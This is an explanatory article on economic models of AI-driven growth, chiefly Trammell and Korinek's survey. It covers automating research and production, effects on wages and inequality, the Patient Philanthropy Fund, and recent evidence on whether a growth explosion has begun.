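If machines replace researchers but production still needs workers, a 1% improvement in technology raises output by 1%, which pays for 1% more research machines. When λ/β is 1/3, these machines improve technology by another 1/3%, then 1/9%, and so on, for a total of 1.5%. Growth sustains itself without more people only if each round is at least as big as the one before, which requires λ/β to be at least 1, and growth explodes if λ/β is above 1.

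At a value of 1/3, automating research raises long-run growth only from *g*_L/3 to *g*_L/2, where *g*_L is the population growth rate. If the population grows by 1% a year, long-run growth rises from 0.33% to 0.5% a year. If the population is constant, growth still falls toward zero.

A large burst of growth could come first. Trammell and Korinek estimate that with AI software as capable and efficient as the brain, the world's stock of Nvidia chips in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers today. That capacity had been doubling every ten months, and five more years at that pace would multiply it by 64. If the virtual researchers also worked out how to automate production, the acceleration would last.

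The 1/3 figure also comes from human research, and automated research may have higher returns. Extra human researchers are separate brains that communicate slowly, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system. Such a system might also combine more ideas at once than a person can, which would make good ideas easier to find.

Another reason is that AI developers can copy their best researcher. Lorenz Ekerdt and Kai-Jie Wu argue that average ability fell as more people went into research, and put λ/β at about 3/5 after correcting for this. A ratio of 3/5 would raise long-run growth to 1.5*g*_L, but is still too low for growth to sustain itself.

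The estimates above 1 come from computing. Bloom and colleagues' data imply about 5 for semiconductors. For AI software, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson find that the computation needed for a given capability has roughly halved each year, while the number of AI researchers has grown a little more slowly, which puts the ratio above 1. Both figures assume that each field got no help from progress elsewhere, so they probably overstate what it could do alone.

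Automated research could also run into limits that more computing power doesn't remove:

- AI researchers may need data from real economic activity, which grows only as fast as the economy.
- Some experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If this sets a maximum speed for research, automation can only bring growth closer to it. Bloom and colleagues' estimate doesn't rule this out, because it gives the ratio of λ to β, and both could be close to zero.
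- Companies invest in research to profit from a temporary lead. If rivals overtake them sooner, they have less reason to invest. Aghion, Jones and Jones have a model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason.

### Automating both

If machines can do both production and research, each improvement in technology raises output much more, and so pays for much more research. With land at 5% of income, a 1% improvement eventually raises output by 20%, as in the land example. At a λ/β of 1/3, the resulting research improves technology by a further 6.7% or so, and growth explodes. The general condition is

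λ/β > 1 − α

With α at 95%, any λ/β above 1/20 is enough for a Type II explosion, and even the pessimistic value of 1/3 is well above that. Without land, any positive value would be enough, a result already in the GPI paper.

Land or energy could still become scarcer and take a growing share of income. At a λ/β of 1/3, their share would have to rise from 5% to a third before growth stopped accelerating. So the survey's case for explosive growth doesn't need optimistic estimates of research productivity if machines can also do the physical work. Trammell and Korinek point out that the economist Michael Kremer used the same kind of feedback to explain a million years of accelerating population growth, with more people having more ideas, which let the world feed more people.

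If research has a maximum speed, automating production still gives a Type I explosion, provided land is not a constraint.

### What happens to wages

Trammell and Korinek call the effect on wages "deeply uncertain". The average wage is the labour share times output per worker, and full automation pushes these in opposite directions. When machines can replace workers in production and only machines improve, the result depends on land and on how closely the machines resemble workers:

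| | Imperfect substitutes | Perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| No land constraint | wages rise rapidly | wages stagnate |
| Land has a fixed share of income | wages rise only if ρ is below the share that doesn't go to land | wages fall towards zero |

Trammell and Korinek compare robots to immigrants. If newcomers have different skills from the locals, the locals gain on average by specialising, though some may lose. If the newcomers have identical skills, local wages return to their earlier level after investment catches up. But if land is limited, more workers of any kind make each one less productive.

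If land receives 5% of income, wages rise only if ρ is below 0.95, which means an elasticity of substitution below 20. Wages can therefore rise even if machines are very close substitutes for people. If land receives 20%, the elasticity has to be below 5.

Wages can also fall without a land constraint, if robots draw investment away from the equipment that people work with. In the survey's example, when equipment earns a third of the income where people work, wages rise only if technology for workers improves more than half as fast as robots do. But wages can rise even under perfect substitution if technology keeps making workers themselves more productive.

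Some people may also prefer to buy certain things from humans. Spending on horses has not approached zero since the car replaced them for most purposes, and Korinek suggests that childcare, sport and religious services may keep people in demand. The models can't determine how much anyone would pay for human work or which technologies people will develop. The wage results depend heavily on those technologies.

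### From a range of possibilities to robust results

The GPI paper, whose subtitle begins "A guide to the vast range of possibilities", ends with a table of 25 scenarios. In some of them, AI leaves growth unchanged or slows it. Trammell and Korinek argue in the paper that economists had neglected growth explosions because they were used to studying models that fit the Kaldor facts, not because theory ruled explosions out.

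The US National Bureau of Economic Research issued a version of the paper in October 2023, while Trammell was still at Oxford. The models and the table had barely changed, but Trammell and Korinek had revised the abstract to say that sufficiently advanced AI "is likely to deliver both effects", meaning faster growth and a lower labour share. They also discussed large language models such as GPT-4 in the new introduction.

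Trammell had moved to Stanford by the September 2025 revision, which is about half as long and has 12 scenarios in its table. Trammell and Korinek call it a robust finding that automating production would dramatically speed up growth and push the labour share towards zero. They are more cautious about automating research, which might not transform growth if nothing else were automated. The *Annual Review of Economics* published the survey in 2026, according to the paper's NBER page.

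The main mechanisms date from the GPI years: machines that build machines, the task model, and the feedback between production and research. The calculation with land at 5%, the count of virtual researchers, and the general conditions for wages came in 2025.

The revision's wording is stronger largely because its question is narrower. It defines transformative AI as AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labour to drive growth on its own. Under this definition, scenarios in which production still depends on workers count as transformative only if automated research drives the growth. "Robust" means that the result holds in nearly all the models once such AI exists. It is not a prediction that such AI will arrive, although Trammell and Korinek write in their conclusion that these changes could come "within decades or even years".

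Even then, official statistics might not show the acceleration. Trammell pointed out in *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (February 2025) that GDP growth is an average of the growth in output of each good, weighted by its share of spending. If output of machine-made goods grew by 50% a year but only 1% of spending went to them, and output of everything else grew by 1%, GDP would grow by about 1.5%. This can't happen in the survey's main production models because they have only one kind of output.

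## How donors and economists used the two works

### The Patient Philanthropy Fund

In October 2021 Founders Pledge, a London charity that helps entrepreneurs give away money from the sale of their companies, launched the Patient Philanthropy Fund to put patient giving into practice. The fund began with $1 million from donors including Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Founders Pledge says on its *Patient Philanthropy Fund* page that Trammell's research on the timing of giving inspired its own work on the subject. Trammell sits on the fund's five-person management committee with Eva Vivalt, the investor Luke Ding, Max Daniel of Open Philanthropy, and Sjir Hoeijmakers, who led the fund's creation.

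The fund's committee has no formula for when to spend and will make a large grant when it sees an extraordinary need or opportunity, which could take years or centuries. Until then the money is invested in a low-fee global share index, and the committee practises by giving away less than 1% of the fund each year. Founders Pledge pays the running costs and holds the fund as a trust inside its British charity. The fund is to become an independent charity when it reaches $100 million, or after ten years if it has at least $10 million by then.

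The fund is far from either figure. By November 2026 it held about $3.25 million. With a 7% return and no new donations, it would hold about $4.5 million on its tenth anniversary.

The fund's three grants so far total $9,993. The largest, $5,393 in September 2025, went to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing. That is about 0.17% of the fund. A patient funder alone in her cause would spend about 2.5% a year if η were 2. But the fund shares its cause with much larger funders, and in Trammell's model a small patient funder in that situation should spend nothing yet.

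The launch met with scepticism in the philanthropy press. In *A New Fund Wants to Embrace "Patient Philanthropy"*, Rojc (2021) called the fund "kind of superfluous" because foundations and other charitable accounts already have trillions of dollars invested. Rojc argued that in a disaster the world lacks the will to spend that money, and that even $100 million left to grow for decades would amount to no more than a billionaire can commit on a whim. He thought the fund would do better to pick one threat and build expertise in it. Trammell had told Vox that the fund would do the most good if need rose sharply or other funding fell.

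Most endowments are not reserved for protecting future generations, so their existence doesn't make the fund redundant. Rojc's point about size is harder to answer, because $100 million growing at 5% a year becomes about $1.1 billion in fifty years, which several living donors could match. Trammell's result is that a small patient fund can do a lot of good for its size, but that good may still be very little compared with the harm from a global catastrophe.

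### How fast should a movement spend?

A social movement can also invest in people. In the summer of 2020 Nuño Sempere, a research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, began a project on this with Trammell as his mentor. Their paper, *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, treats a movement as a stock of money and a stock of members. The movement can use its money and members for direct work, such as delivering malaria nets, or for recruiting. Unspent money earns a return *r*. Without recruiting, membership gradually shrinks as people leave or die. Each member's productivity grows at a rate γ, in line with the wider economy.

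They call the movement patient if

δ < *r* − γη

The condition follows from the Ramsey equation, in which a funder wants spending to grow at (*r* − δ)/η a year. The inequality holds when that rate is higher than γ. With a 5% return and 2% productivity growth, a movement is patient if its δ is below 3% when η = 1, or below 1% when η = 2.

Sempere and Trammell find that if recruiting has plausible diminishing returns, the size of a patient movement approaches a constant. The movement should recruit up to a point, after which its work can grow only through money and more productive members.

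A common argument for spending now is that much of longtermist donors' spending pays for research, careers, books and community-building, which may later bring more people and money to the cause. In the two decades to 2020, longtermism arguably gained resources much faster than the stock market did. If so, caring about the far future doesn't by itself favour saving. A patient donor should fund recruitment as long as the best opportunities return more than the market. A donor who expects a crisis soon may have more reason to keep cash ready.

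New longtermists, unlike poor families who receive cash, can keep investing in the cause, but only if they stay in the movement. Dickens estimates that 10% of effective altruists leave each year. If longtermists leave at the same rate, half will be gone within seven years, and the movement will have to keep replacing them.

Tristan Cook modelled spending on AI risk and found that its funders should spend faster. He opposes more saving mainly because he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a person can, fairly soon. If he thought AGI was less likely than not this century, he would almost certainly want the effective altruist community to spend less now.

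Cook also asks what a separate patient fund adds. Open Philanthropy and other large funders already keep most of their capital for later years. A donor has reason to save on top of that only if she has a specific disagreement with their values, beliefs or pace of spending. She might think, for example, that AGI is further off than they expect, that good grants are scarce today, or that money will still be useful after AGI. Donors who disagree could also trade. The one who wants to save gives to the other's favourite charity now, and the other gives to the saver's choice later.

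### Waiting when advanced AI may be near

Trammell accepted in the 2020 interview that donors who expect transformative AI soon have a reason to spend now. The 2025 revision of the survey is more urgent. Trammell and Korinek write that "we may have limited time" to design institutions that can cope with the change. They suggest that even modest efforts to understand and shape it may be the most valuable work economists can do.

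On global poverty, Trammell still favours waiting longer before spending. He defended this view in the comments on *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, a forum post about the donations that effective altruists expected from employees of Anthropic, an AI company that went public in November 2026. A critic argued that starting economic growth in a poor country today must be at least a thousand times better than starting it in a century. Trammell replied with a hypothetical country that will stay poor for 200 years unless someone intervenes, where growth would raise people's welfare from 1 unit a year to 2. Spending $1 million now has a 1% chance of starting that growth, while investing the money for a century first raises the chance to 4%.

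- Spending now gains 1% × 200 years = 2 units on average.
- Waiting gains 4% × 100 years = 4 units.

With these probabilities, waiting is better if the country would otherwise stay poor for more than about 133 years. The critic objected that transformative AI could make every country grow quickly within the century. In the example, the saved money would then have no use. Trammell added that he wants donors to delay somewhat more than they do, but doesn't think the ideal amount of spending on poverty today is zero.

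Another commenter on the post thought Trammell's views had "aged very well". The commenter wrote that if effective altruists had listened to him, they might have put aside much of the money from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a major donor until it collapsed in 2022. Someone disagreed, replying that FTX's Future Fund had awarded only about $150–200 million and that creditors could have reclaimed much of it, especially if it was unspent. Some organisations did return money, voluntarily or in settlements.

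The reply is the stronger argument. If grantees had saved FTX money, creditors could still have claimed it, and grantees could not have saved donations that FTX never paid out. Saving to give later also doesn't help a movement that depends on one donor's fortune.

### What later papers took from the survey

Economists have mostly used the survey as an overview of the field. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) cite it in one sentence as "a useful survey" and build their model from earlier work on tasks that the survey also draws on. Their influence on the survey is clearer, since its 2025 revision discusses their results at length.

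Korinek and Suh rank tasks by how much computation a machine needs to do them. If there is no upper limit on that computation and enough very hard tasks remain, wages can rise forever. If there is a limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse. They simulate full automation within 20 years and within five, the two ends of a range that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023. In both simulations, growth becomes about ten times faster than under business as usual. In another scenario, AI automates many tasks at once but leaves a long tail of harder ones. Wages collapse at first, then recover once enough capital has accumulated to make workers scarce again.

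In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), Maresca thanks Trammell for comments but cites the survey only in the conclusion, for the possibility that growth itself accelerates. The paper extends a model by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, in which people who expect to be much richer want to save less, so interest rates rise before transformative AI arrives. Maresca adds a contest for wealth. When AI replaces workers, the income that had been their wages goes to households in proportion to the capital each owns at that moment.

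Households therefore race to accumulate capital, but because they all do it, nobody gets ahead. One-year interest rates start at about 10% or 16%, depending on the forecast of when AI arrives, compared with about 3% without the race. Households in the model also save about 80% of output at first, which Maresca admits is extreme, so the direction of the effect is more believable than its size.

A 2025 paper by Tom Davidson, Halperin, Tom Houlden and Korinek comes closest to extending a result in the survey. The survey gives the condition under which automated research and production speed each other up enough to make growth explosive. According to Trammell and Korinek, the paper generalises this condition to a model in which better chips and better software both add virtual researchers.

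In 2026, literature reviews cite the survey as a standard reference. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) lists it among the models of transformative AI, for its conditions under which automation changes growth and the labour share, but takes no equation from it there. The revision also reached readers outside universities through *AI could trigger explosive growth*, a news report in the trade publication Central Banking.

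### "Capital in the 22nd Century"

Trammell has taken the survey's results furthest, by asking who would own the machines. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), he and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think Piketty was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulate more capital, each machine earns less and workers earn more. This corrects the growth in inequality, but the correction disappears once machines can replace workers.

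Trammell and Patel report inequality in the United States using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would become as unequal as wealth. But poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes, which would gain little from automation. Trammell and Patel suggest 0.95 as an illustration of where income inequality could settle if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

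Inequality would keep rising if some families saved more or had better investments. Private companies, which most people can't invest in, already hold 19% of US corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000. The most persistent savers would eventually own nearly everything. Their wealth would compound as Trammell recommends to patient donors, but it would benefit private heirs. Trammell and Patel think that unless the rich become far more generous than they have ever been, essentially the only remedy is a global, highly progressive tax on capital or its income.

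In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht argues that they jump to an extreme case. Labour's share can reach zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people at everything, or if capital accumulates forever. Capital can accumulate forever only if the return on new machines stays above depreciation plus the 3–5% a year that savers demand. Rapid progress makes this harder, because this year's chips lose value when better ones arrive. Capital's share might rise to 60% or 70% and stop there.

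How much this matters depends on the numbers. In the survey's model with gross substitutes, an extra machine always produces at least *A* a year, however many there are. If owners need 35% to cover depreciation and waiting, capital accumulates forever when *A* is 50% but not when it is 20%. But if machines keep improving at a steady rate, *A* keeps rising while the yearly loss from obsolescence stays the same. Obsolescence then only delays endless accumulation, unless land or energy becomes a limit.

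Albrecht's objection to the tax is stronger for the years before full automation. While workers still matter, a tax on capital leaves them with fewer machines and lowers their wages. Trammell and Patel propose the tax for a world where that is no longer true, so the two sides disagree partly about which period to plan for. In another reply, *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that economic debates about AI often rest on unstated assumptions, some of them false or absurd.

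The academic paper *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) cites the essay for the point that as long as human thinking remains essential, more and more capital should go to the tasks people do. Trammell returned to the subject in June 2026 with a short guide to proposals for sharing wealth after AGI, which he wrote with Anson Ho for Epoch AI.

### Has the break begun?

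In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), written before the survey, William Nordhaus set out several tests for an approaching growth explosion. If one were near, productivity growth should be speeding up and capital's share of income should be heading towards 100%. He concluded that it was not near. According to a forum summary of the paper, *Are we approaching the singularity?*, he did not expect one before 2100.

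In September 2025 Trammell and Korinek reported that updating the tests to 2025 did not change the conclusion. Capital and labour were still gross complements, growth was not rising, and computers and software were not taking over the capital stock. Capital's share had risen modestly at most, for reasons that probably had little to do with AI. They also found little sign in robot and computer supply chains that machines were starting to reproduce themselves.

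The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* now follows Nordhaus's indicators, with monthly updates. The lab has also tracked interest rates, which should rise if people expect explosive growth, and a measure of how much of a product's price ultimately goes to capital. Suppose a robot sells for $100. Its maker pays $40 to the factory's owners, $20 to workers and $40 for parts. If the parts supplier pays half of that $40 to capital, capital's share of the robot's price is 60%. If the share approached 100% for robots and everything that goes into them, machines would be building machines with almost no human work.

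Since the revision, AI's effect on investment has become much easier to see. Liberty Street Economics (2026), the New York Fed's blog, puts capital spending commitments by six large AI companies at roughly $300 billion in 2025. The demand has raised input prices and is now affecting consumer electronics. Productivity gains are harder to find. Trammell and Korinek cite a 2025 study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that large language models had so far brought only modest improvements.

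*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports a more optimistic view, that US productivity growth doubled in 2025 because companies are starting to benefit from earlier investments. This is the later part of what economists call a J-curve. Companies first spend heavily on reorganising their work, and official statistics largely miss this investment, so measured productivity lags before it rises. The theory is plausible, but it makes weak figures hard to interpret, since they fit both a delayed gain and no gain. Even a doubling would be small compared with the survey's example with land, in which growth becomes about 13 times as fast.

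Forecasts for the next few years also vary widely. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) model the US economy to 2030 under modest, substantial and extreme change. In the modest case, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030 and raises unemployment by about a tenth of a point.

Trammell and Korinek warn that steady data can't rule out a sudden change. If AI first automates AI research, capabilities could advance very quickly before they have much effect on GDP. Automated production should give more warning, because companies would first have to build robots and factories, and that spending would appear in supply-chain figures.
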